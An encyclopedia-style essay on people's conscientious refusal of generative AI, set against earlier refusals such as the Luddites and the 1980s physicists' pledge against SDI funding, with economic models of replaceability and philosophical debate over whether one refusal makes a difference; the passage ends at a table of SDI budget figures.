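# Conscientious refusal of AI and its effects on how technology develops

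## What it means to refuse a technology

Conscientious refusal of a technology means declining, for reasons of conscience, to use, build, supply or contribute to it when one could do so. People have refused weapons work, factory machinery and the internet on these grounds, and some now refuse generative artificial intelligence, software that produces text, images and computer code on request.

*Why I don't use generative AI*, a March 2026 essay by an academic programmer, explains one such refusal. By then most of the programmer's colleagues used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The essay mainly argues that each use adds a little to the power of an industry that does harm with it, because AI companies put their models into search engines, code editors and ordinary websites and treat heavy use as a sign that people want the product. The programmer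 also worries about complicity, since colleagues' talk about how useful the tools are draws other people to try them, and does not want to add to that pull. The essay also objects that code from a model has no author whose intentions a reader can work out, and that relying on it might dull the programmer's own mind. Refusal is hard to count when objections to the industry are mixed with reasons like these, which would apply just as well to a tool from a blameless company. The programmer doubts that even an open-source model trained on freely given data would appeal.

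A user who refuses a technology, whether entirely or only for certain purposes, is abstaining. A boycott is an organised refusal to buy from, work with or deal with a target until it changes its conduct. Sweidan and Ejercito (2022), in *Non-user*, treat boycotts as the collective form of voluntary non-use, in which some participants only suspend their use while others leave for good. The programmer's abstention is not a boycott, since nobody organised it and it sets no conditions for ending. An opt-out is a notice or setting by which someone says that their work or data may not be used. People confuse opt-outs with abstention in everyday speech. Some of the people in The Washington Post's *The people who refuse to use AI*, a report from October 2025, turn off the AI answers in Google's search results. This is abstention, and it does not stop a company from training a model on what they have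 written. Others decline automated transcription at medical appointments, which is partly abstention and partly an opt-out, because they avoid the tool and keep their own words out of it.

### Non-users who are not refusers

Many people who don't use a technology haven't refused it. Researchers used to mistakenly treat everyone offline as someone in need of a connection. *(Re)Examining the Non-Use of ICT* (Kellner, Massou and Morelli, 2010) credits the technology scholar Sally Wyatt with much of the shift away from this view. Wyatt's *Non-Users Also Matter* (2003) sorts non-users into four kinds, based on whether they have ever used the technology and whether they stay away by choice.

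Resisters have never used the technology and do not want to. The closest group in a Pew Research Center survey (2003) is Americans who stayed offline while their families used the internet at home, some of them proudly and on principle. Rejecters tried the technology and gave it up. Pew classed 17 per cent of American non-users as "Net Dropouts", many of whom had had trouble with their computers or disliked the internet. Excluded people never got access because they lacked money, skills or infrastructure. *Why study technology non-use?* (Baumer, Ames and colleagues) gives the example of rural Kenya, where Facebook was nominally free but in practice a luxury. Expelled people had access and lost it against their will, for example because of cost or because a college closed their account. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Understanding low and discontinued Internet use amongst young people in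 Britain* describes young people close to this position, many of them homeless, unemployed or isolated.

The excluded and the expelled cannot refuse, because refusing requires being able to take part. Resisters and rejecters do choose, but Wyatt's scheme does not distinguish their reasons, and many of those reasons have nothing to do with conscience. In Wellington, New Zealand, a council housing complex gave its tenants a free computer room. Crump and McIlroy's *The digital divide* reports a survey of 125 tenants who did not use it. Of these, 63 per cent had no interest in doing so, and lack of interest was the reason picked most often from a list of eleven. Crump and McIlroy call these tenants resisters, which is correct in Wyatt's sense, although they were indifferent to the room.

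Caution can be hard to separate from conscience. One rough test is whether a person would still refuse the technology if its defects were fixed. A government statistician in California told The Washington Post that he avoids ChatGPT because a single invented figure in a federal dataset would wreck the agency's credibility. He would presumably use a tool that never invented figures, so his refusal seems to be caution. Privacy objections can be of either kind. A person worried about their own records is being cautious, while a person who objects to a company's surveillance of everybody has a moral complaint that better settings will not resolve.

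*'AI Veganism'*, an August 2025 article from Georgia Tech, makes a prediction from a similar idea. In the usual account of how technologies spread, hesitant people come round as they get used to them. Vegans' reasons do not fade with familiarity, and the article suggests that some AI abstainers' reasons may not either. Older evidence gives some grounds for doubt, since two-thirds of the internet dropouts in Pew's study thought they would go back online.

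How people describe themselves is also a poor guide to what they use. In *Social media's have-nots*, Page, Wisniewski and colleagues interviewed 17 self-described non-users of social media and found that many of them used it for work but did not count that as use. In 2025, Axios' *The AI resisters* found a similar overlap between AI sceptics and AI users.

Workers in an ordinary strike over pay withhold their labour, but they would make the same product for better money. The 2023 strikes by American screenwriters and actors were a borderline case between a strike of this kind and the refusal of a technology. Among other things, the two unions wanted legal protection against companies that train AI on their members' work without consent or compensation. The demand for consent was closer to refusal than the demand for compensation, which concerned the terms on which the work was used.

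Sabotage also differs from refusal in that it can stop other people from using a technology. The Luddites were English textile workers who, from 1811, broke the knitting frames and mechanised looms that a new class of industrialists had imposed on them. They organised under the name of a legendary leader, Ned Ludd, to keep the real organisers secret, as a review of Brian Merchant's history *Blood in the Machine* in Overland explains. The state responded with a huge military deployment and, as the geographer Thomas Dekeyser notes in Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, with mass hangings. Refusers seldom face such punishment. An owner could have replaced a weaver who declined to work a frame, but breaking the frame took it away from everybody, including workers willing to use it. The Luddites also objected to particular machines for particular reasons, which is lost when people use their name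 as an insult today. A software engineer in Chicago told The Washington Post that admitting to using no AI at work means "outing yourself as potentially a Luddite".

### The long history

*Techno-negative* (Dekeyser, 2026) gives the fullest account of such episodes, from ancient Greece to the French computer saboteurs of the 1980s. It covers medieval monks who banned tools, seventeenth-century loom burners and people who smashed street lanterns. In a podcast from the book's publisher, the University of Minnesota Press, Dekeyser says that new technologies have more often than not met pockets of people trying to undo them. On this reading, these people were usually fighting over the question of who counts as fully human, as well as over money or convenience. Colonial powers, for instance, answered that question by pointing to the machines that other peoples lacked.

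Dekeyser's "refusal" is wider than the sense defined above. It includes the computer saboteurs of Clodo, a group of IT workers who set fire to the Toulouse offices of Philips Data Systems and CII-Honeywell-Bull in April 1980. They could have withheld their skills instead. Other cases fit the narrower sense better. Dekeyser's *"Technophobe!" A Short History of An Insult* describes Tolstoy Farm, which Mahatma Gandhi founded in South Africa in the early 1910s, and where members lived by handicraft and farming without European machinery. The essay also describes MOVE, a Philadelphia commune that gave up electricity and running water. In 1985 police bombed its house from a helicopter and killed eleven people, five of them children. Dekeyser thinks that years of newspaper stories about fearful, backward savages helped make the attack acceptable. That may be so, but MOVE was also an armed group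 that had exchanged fire with the police, so its dislike of machines can explain only part of what happened.

The essay's more general point is that calling someone a "technophobe" treats their reasons for refusing as a symptom, so nobody has to answer them. This matters for the definition because people who refuse for reasons of conscience can explain their refusal, and others can dispute it.

A history of people who fought machines can show that refusal was common, but it cannot by itself show how often they changed anything. Dekeyser also thinks that refusing has become harder, because computing now runs through people's work and friendships in a way that looms never did. Merchant, in the same podcast, was less sure, and pointed to students in New York who have given up their phones. For AI, the difficulty is partly practical. Abstainers told The Washington Post that companies keep adding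 AI to phones and office software, and that some employers require it. Baumer and colleagues call someone who wants to stop using a technology but has not done so a "lagging resister".

### Keeping out of a wrong, and changing the outcome

A refuser may want to avoid taking part in a wrong, to change the outcome, or both. The programmer wants both to avoid endorsing a harmful industry and to affect what happens, however slightly, by not adding to its usage figures.

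Results can test a refusal only as an attempt to change something. A programmer who refuses to use LLMs has not endorsed them, even if every colleague uses them. People may dispute whether the thing refused is wrong, or whether using it makes anyone complicit, but those are moral questions, and a refusal's effect does not settle whether it is right. The claim that refusing will reduce usage is causal and may be false. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the loss of one customer is very hard to detect, and another customer, worker or supplier will often fill the gap.

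Someone who only wants to avoid taking part can refuse silently, but someone who wants a company to change its plans generally needs the company to notice. Being noticed carries risks. Several tech workers spoke to The Washington Post anonymously, partly because criticizing AI could hurt their standing at work.

### What refusers withhold and what might change

What people can withhold from a technology depends on their role. Workers can withhold labour, and researchers can withhold knowledge by avoiding a line of work or not publishing a result. Companies can withhold supplies, customers can refuse to buy, and artists and writers can withhold their creative work, which now includes refusing its use as training material.

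Each of these could alter a technology's trajectory by changing its pace (how fast people develop and adopt it), its direction (which versions they build and for what uses), or the rules that govern it. Those rules range from statutes and contracts to house policies. A music venue in Oakland, California, for example, announced in 2025 that it would no longer accept show fliers made with AI.

Refusal can also change the direction in which a technology develops, which is the easiest effect to overlook. *How Users Matter*, the essay collection in which Wyatt's chapter appeared, includes cases where resistance and non-use led to changes and improvements in the technology, such as the telephone in rural America. Refusal of that kind may leave the technology more widespread than before. It may also create a niche while the mainstream stays the same. Vegans are at most about 4 per cent of Americans,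 according to estimates in the Georgia Tech article. Companies make whole product lines for them, but those products are weak evidence that veganism has changed how most meat is produced.

### What would count as evidence

A claim that refusal made a difference first requires a measured change in the pace, direction or rules of a technology's development. Pledges and declarations are not enough, because people describe their own use loosely. Sweidan and Ejercito add that non-use cannot be observed the way use can, so the measurement usually has to come from sales, staffing, delays, contract terms or the text of laws.

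A claim that refusal had an effect also needs a comparison with a similar place, firm or technology where nobody refused. If there isn't one, the claim has to rest on a plausible counterfactual, an argued account of what would have happened had nobody refused. For example, Kellner and colleagues report that growth in the number of internet users slowed in developed countries after 2002. Later surveys mostly found that people offline saw no need for the internet, so the slowdown would probably have come without any campaign against it, even if a campaigner had claimed the credit. Likewise, ChatGPT's growth does not prove that abstainers had no effect, since it might have grown faster without them.

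The remaining check is whether the technology was already failing when people refused it. Residents showed little interest in Wellington's free computer room, but this may have been partly a response to bad service. The room had no internet connection on opening day, followed by months of faulty disk drives and dropped connections, and volunteers sometimes left the door locked. Of the non-users surveyed, 82 per cent did not know the opening hours. Larger technologies can also lose customers, staff and investors because they work badly or cost too much, while some of those who leave give principled reasons. The order of events can help distinguish refusal from failure, as can records from the time that show what worried the people in charge when they changed course.

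## Does one refusal make a difference?

People who refuse a technology often hear that someone else will take their place. Philosophers still discuss this objection using a case from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), a debate over whether an act's consequences alone make it right or wrong.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.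 He admits that the other chemist's zeal worries him, which is partly why he made the offer.

### Two answers for George

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good, so they would say George should take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. It does not matter to a utilitarian that George himself would be doing the research, since someone will do it anyway. Williams called the principle behind this "negative responsibility", meaning that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do.

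Williams thought a utilitarian would still tell George to take the job, despite the guilt he would feel in it and the example he would set. If taking the job is right, guilt about it is a mistake, and a utilitarian has little reason to give it weight. George is also too obscure for many people to copy him.

Williams thought that George would be wrong to take the job because of integrity, by which he meant the connection between what people do and the convictions around which they have built their lives. A utilitarian would have George treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one satisfaction among many, and drop it because another chemist's ambitions make refusing the worse choice overall. Williams found this absurd, though he did not think that integrity always takes priority. In his other case, an army captain offers a traveller called Jim the chance to shoot one captive to save nineteen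 others, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot.

Williams sets up the story so that George's refusal makes things worse, and his argument does not depend on the refusal doing any good. The argument therefore gives a reason not to take part in a wrong, but it does not help someone who refuses in order to slow a technology down.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013), a founder of the effective altruism movement, grants that Williams may be right about George but argues that few people are in George's position. He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. If she declines, another engineer will do the same work and probably give away much less. Her taking the job makes nobody worse off, and she might even find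 ways to cut the company's emissions. MacAskill thinks that many young people have no deep conviction against such work, and that others, such as a climate campaigner who turns down a salary that could pay for climate projects, have misunderstood their own convictions. Friedrich Engels, by contrast, worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx.

One objection is that an industry's workers can do enormous harm together even if each of them is replaceable. According to a post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, the people who packaged mortgages into securities could not undo the damage by giving away everything they ever earned. MacAskill compares what happens when a worker does a job with what would happen if somebody else did it, so his reasoning can excuse every worker individually. It also depends on somebody else actually taking the job.

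### How many refusers the market replaces

Economics offers a way to estimate how many will. Suppose a group of users who together bought q units of a product stops buying it. Sellers now have q units that nobody wants at the old price, so the price falls. Producers then make fewer units because each one earns less, while the remaining customers buy more because each one is cheaper. The price stops falling once the cut in production and the extra purchases add up to q units.

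The elasticity of supply, Es, is the percentage by which producers cut output when the price falls by one per cent. The elasticity of demand, Ed, is the percentage by which customers increase their purchases (economists usually write it with a minus sign, which is left out here). If the price falls by x per cent in a market of Q units, producers cut Es × x per cent of Q and customers add Ed × x per cent of Q. The two must add up to q, so producers absorb the fraction Es/(Es + Ed) and customers absorb the rest. The net effect of the withdrawal is the producers' part:

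**Fall in output = q × Es/(Es + Ed)**

*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) cites an estimate of 0.76 for chicken meat, which means that farms raise about 76 fewer birds for every 100 that people stop buying. The other 24 go to people who buy more because chicken has become cheaper. The formula gives this value when producers respond about three times as strongly to price as customers do.

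When workers withdraw, the replacements come from the other side of the market. Suppose that q engineers refuse a kind of work. Employers are now short of q people, so they raise wages. Higher wages bring in other engineers, which is replacement, and also lead employers to do without some of the posts, which is the net effect. Es now measures how readily other workers come in, and Ed measures how readily employers cut jobs:

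**Fall in employment = q × Ed/(Es + Ed)**

In a hypothetical field of 10,000 engineers, 100 refuse to continue. The elasticity of labour demand (Ed) is 0.5, so employers cut 0.5 per cent of jobs when wages rise by 1 per cent.

| Other engineers willing to step in | Es | Rise in wages | Posts refilled | Posts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 3 | 0.3% | 86 | 14 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 1% | 50 | 50 |
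| Scarce | 0.2 | 1.4% | 29 | 71 |

The same 100 refusals remove five times as many people from the work when the skill is scarce. The older chemist's claim that George's refusal would change nothing fits the extreme case, where replacements are so plentiful that employers do not need to raise wages at all.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism, applied the same model to one person joining an industry. Its article *What does economics tell us about replaceability* concludes that a newcomer adds between zero and one job, and exactly half a job if the two elasticities are equal. A refuser would take away the same amount. The article warns that economists rarely know the elasticities for a particular industry. For example, one study estimated the elasticity of the supply of nurses to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later study estimated it at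 0.1.

Some labour markets do not follow the formula. If a licensing body caps the number of trainee barristers, a candidate who drops out leaves a place for the next in line and the total stays the same. But Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, hire every qualified person they can find. When someone turns down a firm like this, no other candidate gets the place, so the refusal reduces the firm's workforce by almost one person. Supplies can be just as hard to replace, as American prisons found when drug companies stopped selling them drugs for executions.

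80,000 Hours later played down replaceability in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, arguing that if replacement halves a person's true impact, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". This seems right, and it weakens MacAskill's argument about Sophie. If her refusal would remove even half a job from the petrochemical industry, taking the job does some harm that her donations have to outweigh.

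### Tipping points and slack

The formulas work for groups, but no producer adjusts its plans because of one customer. Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* describes the general problem that many people's actions together have a morally significant outcome, yet each person's act seems to make no difference to it. Philosophers have debated this mostly through the example of buying chicken.

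Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan reply that a small chance of a large effect matters as much as a small effect that is certain. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes Norcross's version to attack it. Norcross supposes that each American chicken eater consumes 25 birds a year, and that the industry raises 250,000 fewer birds a year only once 10,000 people give up chicken. Someone who gives up chicken then has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering that reduction. The expected effect is 250,000 birds divided by 10,000, or 25 birds a year, the same number that person would have eaten.

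Mark Budolfson thinks the real chance is usually far smaller, because people know something about where the tipping point lies. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If sales ever passed 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. Norcross's reasoning gives each customer about a one in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, or one extra shirt on average. But anyone who knows Richard's sales history can see that there is almost no chance of him selling exactly 18,001.

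Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar slack at each stage, which can absorb a small drop in demand before it reaches the people who decide how much to produce. Supermarkets send unsold meat to be made into pet food, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mostly by their land and capital, so a tiny change in the price of beef hardly affects them. Turning off the lights at home changes the neighbourhood's voltage too little for a power company to measure.

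McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, accept that supply chains have buffers, but argue that knowing this doesn't help shoppers work out how close they are to a tipping point. Richard's customers know his sales figures and his rule for printing more, while supermarket customers know neither. Isaacs and colleagues start from the combined effect of many purchases. If a million extra purchases lead farms to raise 760,000 more birds, then the expected effects of those purchases must add up to 760,000, so they cannot all be close to zero. Some shoppers may know that their own purchase is unusually unlikely to matter, but most have no reason to think so. Isaacs and colleagues also consider an imaginary restaurant chain that another philosopher designed to be insensitive to demand, and whose monthly order has not changed for ten years. Even there, they calculate an expected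 increase of more than 0.08 birds for each chicken's worth of sandwiches bought.

The Philosophy, et cetera blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) adds that slack cannot separate individual from group action as neatly as Budolfson needs. If there is enough slack to absorb everyone likely to join in, the group will achieve nothing either, and its members have no more reason to act than each person alone.

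Budolfson's critics have the better evidence about chicken, because production has followed demand for decades. But he is right that the answer depends on how a particular industry works, so nobody can apply the chicken figure to AI. AI companies plan ahead and add computing capacity in large blocks, and outsiders can rarely see how much spare capacity they have.

### Where AI does not fit the model

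In the formula for users, a withdrawal affects output by lowering the price, but many people use chatbots for free, so there is no price to lower. A free user who leaves may even save the company money. *Against Vibes Part 2*, a March 2026 essay by Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, suggests that most paid subscriptions lose money too, so a boycott might leave the companies better off. Bowman uses some commercial models that are free to university staff, and counts the cost to the industry as "a small bonus".

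The model also assumes that producers respond to current sales, but AI companies build data centres and train models mainly because they and their investors expect much higher demand later. Bowman even claims that the industry would keep all its present power if every human on earth boycotted it, since it is funded by investment and debt. This might be true at first, but investors put money in because they expect customers, and a boycott on that scale would soon change their minds. In an addendum, Bowman concedes that usage figures may support further investment, and calls this "a pretty compelling argument" against even casual use. The academic programmer whose essay opened the previous section makes the same point. This suggests that users matter mainly through their effect on forecasts of demand, which makes the value of abstaining very hard to estimate. If a few thousand users left, investors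 could fail to notice, or they could take it for the start of a trend, and the effect would then be far larger than the lost fees would suggest.

Rivalry between companies also reduces the effect that the labour formula predicts. A company that believes the leader will take most of the market will pay almost any wage to keep its researchers, so its Ed is very low. If Ed falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example with scarce replacements, the 100 refusals reduce the workforce by about 33 people instead of 71, and wages rise by more than 3 per cent. Refusers can also strengthen a competitor. An engineer who leaves one laboratory may join another, and a campaign such as QuitGPT, which urges people to drop ChatGPT, may lead some users to switch to another chatbot. These moves can change which company leads without slowing the industry.

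The model also assumes many competing firms, whereas AI has only a few large employers. 80,000 Hours analyzes the case of a single dominant employer and finds that one worker matters slightly more there than in a competitive market. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the elasticities.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas compare the market before a refusal with the market after it has settled, which takes time. Few people can take a specialised job immediately, but more can after a few years of training, so Es starts low and rises. In the illustrative example, the field might be 71 people smaller in the first year but only 14 smaller in the long run. The delay in replacing people could matter a great deal if governments were writing rules for the technology in the meantime.

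The formulas also treat all workers as equally good. Employers tend to offer a job to the best candidate first, so a refusal can leave them with someone weaker. MacAskill describes a charity worker who saves ten lives a week and whose replacement would save nine, so taking the job saves one extra life a week, not ten. A weapons laboratory that loses its first choice similarly loses only the difference between that candidate and the replacement. Refusal can also make things worse, as in George's case, where the replacement would have been more dangerous. If the engineers who worry most about AI refuse to work on it, the people who do the work may be less careful on average. Oskar Schindler, another of MacAskill's examples, deliberately ran his munitions factories badly and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. He could have done neither if he had refused to run them.

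Refusals can also persuade others. Williams thought the effect of an example depends on how public the act is and on the standing of the person who does it. The physicists who pledged in the 1980s to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, had standing and refused publicly.

Stigma works more slowly and is harder to measure. MacAskill notes that morally controversial careers often pay more because fewer people want them. If refusals make a job shameful, employers have to pay everyone more, including people with no scruples about it. The industry's costs then rise even if it fills every post. Stigma might also drive out the more scrupulous workers first, which is the problem with George's replacement on a larger scale.

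### Is there a duty to abstain from generative AI?

The previous section's distinction between changing an outcome and not taking part in a wrong also applies to arguments for avoiding generative AI. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht divides the arguments for restricting students' use in the same way.

Bowman rejects the argument that people have a general duty to refuse AI because refusing changes the outcome. He argues that one person's use does not build a data centre or put anyone out of a job, and that whoever passes on poor output is to blame for it. He does accept a duty to deny power to the AI industry, which he thinks is concentrating power in the hands of capital. Ordinary use may not add to the industry's power, but uncritical use does, because it supports the industry's claims. Bowman still mostly refuses to pay for AI, and expects this to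 do more by starting conversations than by costing companies a few dollars a month.

Arguments about taking part in a wrong are meant to hold even if one person makes no difference. McMullen and Halteman describe several from the debate over meat. One holds that shoppers are complicit because they belong to a group whose function is to signal demand, whether or not their own purchases change anything. This argument applies fairly well to AI, since companies and investors rely so much on usage figures. Budolfson doubts that complicity can be established this way. He argues that if one purchase does not affect a company's revenue, it does not benefit the company, and it is unclear how the buyer supports the wrong. His objection applies to complicity understood as helping a wrongdoer. It does not affect Williams's argument, because George's reason for refusing had to do with his own convictions,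 and the laboratory would have hired a chemist either way.

Justice Everywhere's *Should Universities Restrict Generative AI* raises a different objection, that a university avoiding AI to avoid complicity would, to be consistent, also have to ban computers and smartphones, which are made under similarly bad labour and environmental conditions. This is a good argument against an absolute rule, but it is weaker against people who give up what they can easily do without, since many of them could manage without a chatbot but not without a computer.

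Some artists refuse AI for reasons that have little to do with their individual effect. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender (2026)*, a study based on interviews with queer artists, found that many avoided generative AI even though individuals can do little against the companies that build it. They wanted to keep its use from becoming normal and to stand with other artists whose work companies had taken for training without consent. These reasons depend partly on consequences, because norms spread between people, but an artist can value solidarity even if AI use becomes normal anyway.

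Conscience can also lead people to use AI. *Conscience Is Not One-Sided*, a blog post by a teacher at Bucknell University, responds to a defence of writing teachers who refuse to have AI in their classrooms. The teacher agrees that no institution should force AI on those teachers, but brings it into class out of a sense of duty to students who will work in a world where AI is widespread. Both sides can be sincere, so sincerity doesn't show which is right.

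The programmer Alice Cecile accepts most of the moral case against AI but thinks that abstaining is not enough. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) lists surveillance, lost livelihoods, uncredited creators and carbon emissions among the harms, and calls the wish to boycott AI "understandable" and "laudable", but argues that people cannot uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence. Justice Everywhere likewise expects little from a ban at one university, and suggests that universities jointly press AI companies for better labour standards, using their position as customers, research partners and sources of staff.

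Under these formulas, 1,000 engineers who refuse have ten times the effect of 100, and organising them into a group does not by itself change that. A group has more effect if it also makes others less willing to take the vacant places. If a profession persuaded its members not to fill them, so that Es fell from 3 to 0.2 in the example above, the 100 refusals would remove 71 people from the work instead of 14.

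## Scientists who decline weapons research

Real scientists have faced the same choice as George, the chemist Bernard Williams invented. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared Germany would get one first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and on Christmas Eve he left Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Security officers suspected him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union. The authorities let him go on condition that he did not discuss his reasons, so he told colleagues he was worried about his wife in Poland.

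The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb less than seven months after Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos. One physicist among so many could hardly have slowed it by then, and because he kept quiet, nobody else there could follow his example. Rotblat had much more influence afterwards. In 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Leaving Los Alamos probably made people more willing to listen to him, but its effect is hard to separate from that of almost forty years of organising.

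During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out how to predict an aircraft's path so that gunners could hit it. When a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company later asked for a copy of the paper, Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly published his letter in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that he would publish no more work "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He acknowledged that the researcher could request the paper from the government, which owned it. The theory was published as a book in 1949, which made it available to missile designers. Wiener continued to refuse military money, but MIT opened a large laboratory in 1951 to design air defences for the US Air Force.

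Neither man organised other scientists to refuse with him. American physicists tried that in 1985, on a scale that makes the results easier to examine.

### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, researched lasers, particle beams and interceptor rockets that might shoot down Soviet missiles. The Pentagon set up an Office of Innovative Science and Technology within the programme to bring in universities and small firms. The office received about 3,000 inquiries when it began recruiting in the spring of 1985.

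*Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, published in Physics Today in July 1985, reports that James Ionson, the office's director, had claimed in March that academic participation would add prestige to the programme and "influence the Congress to be more generous". MIT's president, Paul Gray, called this manipulative and said, "This university will not be so used." Shortly before Ionson left the post, Charles asked him, for *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, whether the office had partly been a way to win support on campuses. Ionson called the idea "absolute garbage".

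Whatever the office's purpose, academics learned from Ionson's claim that they could withhold something scarce, their departments' reputations. If a Princeton physicist refused to do an experiment, another laboratory could do it, but without the reputation of Princeton's physics department.

At Cornell University, postdoctoral researcher David Wright and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund were already campaigning against SDI grants. The petition they took round the faculty in June 1985, which Physics Today quoted, presented refusal mainly as a way of withholding labour. It described SDI as depending "crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", and the pledge as a step towards halting it. Organisers at Cornell and the University of Illinois later agreed on a common text, reprinted by the American Physical Society (APS), that centred on legitimacy. Its signers called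 SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and argued that researchers who took part would "lend their institution's name to a program of dubious scientific validity" when the programme wanted prestigious universities to help it win votes in Congress. They pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to withdraw support. The pledge was commonly called a boycott, although the signers named no change in the programme that would end their refusal.

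By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They included majorities in 59 physics departments and prominent physicists such as Philip Anderson and Steven Weinberg. Steve Nadis's *After the Boycott* (1988), in the magazine Science for the People, put the total at more than 7,000 in the United States and over 12,000 worldwide.

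In Britain a similar pledge began to circulate in May 1986. Physics Today reported that by early November 545 scientists at 24 universities had signed, out of 1,051 in the departments the pledge had reached. Those departments were not a random sample, since someone in each had to care enough to pass the pledge round. British laboratories and firms had won £25.7 million of SDI contracts by then, and the US defence secretary brought another $10 million on a visit in December.

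A survey gives a better idea of what physicists as a whole thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to telephone 549 randomly chosen members of the APS. Respondents considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent and opposed deploying it by 62 to 23. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it, the part universities would do, by 77 to 21. Many physicists evidently shared the signers' view of the missile shield but did not object to the research.

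A rival group, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, had about 90 signatures in the spring of 1986, around half of them from physicists. Its spokesman told a Senate subcommittee that thousands of scientists agreed with it. He may have been right despite the short list, because scientists who were content with SDI had little reason to sign anything when they could apply for the money. The 3,000 inquiries are probably a better guide to how many such scientists there were, though an inquiry was not a commitment. Signing a pledge to refuse SDI money could also mean giving up little, if SDI would never have funded the scientist's field.

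### Who did the work instead

Some refusers gave up income. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day, after concluding that nobody could write trustworthy software for the missile shield. He knew that his resignation would not stop the programme, but Nadis quotes him as saying that if everyone who knew it could not work refused to take part, "there will be no program". Richard Ruquist left a well-paid job with a defence contractor in 1987.

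Many scientists did not join the pledge. By February 1986 Ionson's office had awarded 94 research contracts, worth $19.3 million, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a fact sheet by GAO, Congress's auditors. That is one contract for every 32 inquiries. The inquiries came from firms as well as universities, and many would never have become serious proposals, but a fraction of them would have been enough to fill the places. As with the capped places for trainee barristers, the next candidate in line could take whatever somebody declined. At that ratio the pledge could lower the quality of the researchers but hardly reduce their number. Ionson reportedly said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one", which suggests that he had noticed some effect on quality.

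In fiscal 1985, universities held 66 of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) contracts that the General Accounting Office could classify, worth $18.6 million, or 1.9 per cent of the money. Large companies held 75 per cent. Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, told Physics Today that very little SDI research was basic research. If every university had refused, the other 98 per cent of the spending could have gone ahead.

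The university office's funding rose from $28 million in fiscal 1985 to $111 million in 1986, while the signatures were coming in. Some of the increase was for small businesses and for medical uses of lasers, but funding for the core research programme more than tripled, from $24 million to about $76 million. Even at Cornell, where the pledge began, an electrical engineer named J.R. Shealy used SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals.

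Figures for SDI's university contracts alone are harder to trace after that, but overall Pentagon research funding for universities kept rising, from $940 million in 1985 to $1.07 billion in 1986. The Department of Defense's *The University Role in Defense Research and Development* (1987) mentions "an abundance of unfunded proposals". A later Department of Defense tally, which counts only larger contracts, shows awards to educational institutions rising again, from $1.42 billion in 1986 to $1.46 billion in 1987. Sweet reported in *Physics Today* in 1986 that a growing number of physicists were signing petitions against SDI while SDI and the rest of the Pentagon funded an increasing share of physics.

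Junior scientists found it harder to refuse weapons work. Graduates increasingly complained to the American Institute of Physics about their job prospects outside defence, and a typical graduate blamed the trouble of finding a job on not wanting to do "defense-related work". At an American Physical Society meeting, the Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz proposed a worldwide strike by physicists, and his audience responded with "more-or-less friendly tolerance". The students were more interested in his other proposal, to collect proper data on military and civilian jobs for physics graduates.

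### What happened to the money

The pledge aimed to change minds in Congress, so any success should show in the budget. The figures below come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* and cover the Pentagon's part of the programme. An American fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) | Share granted |
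|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
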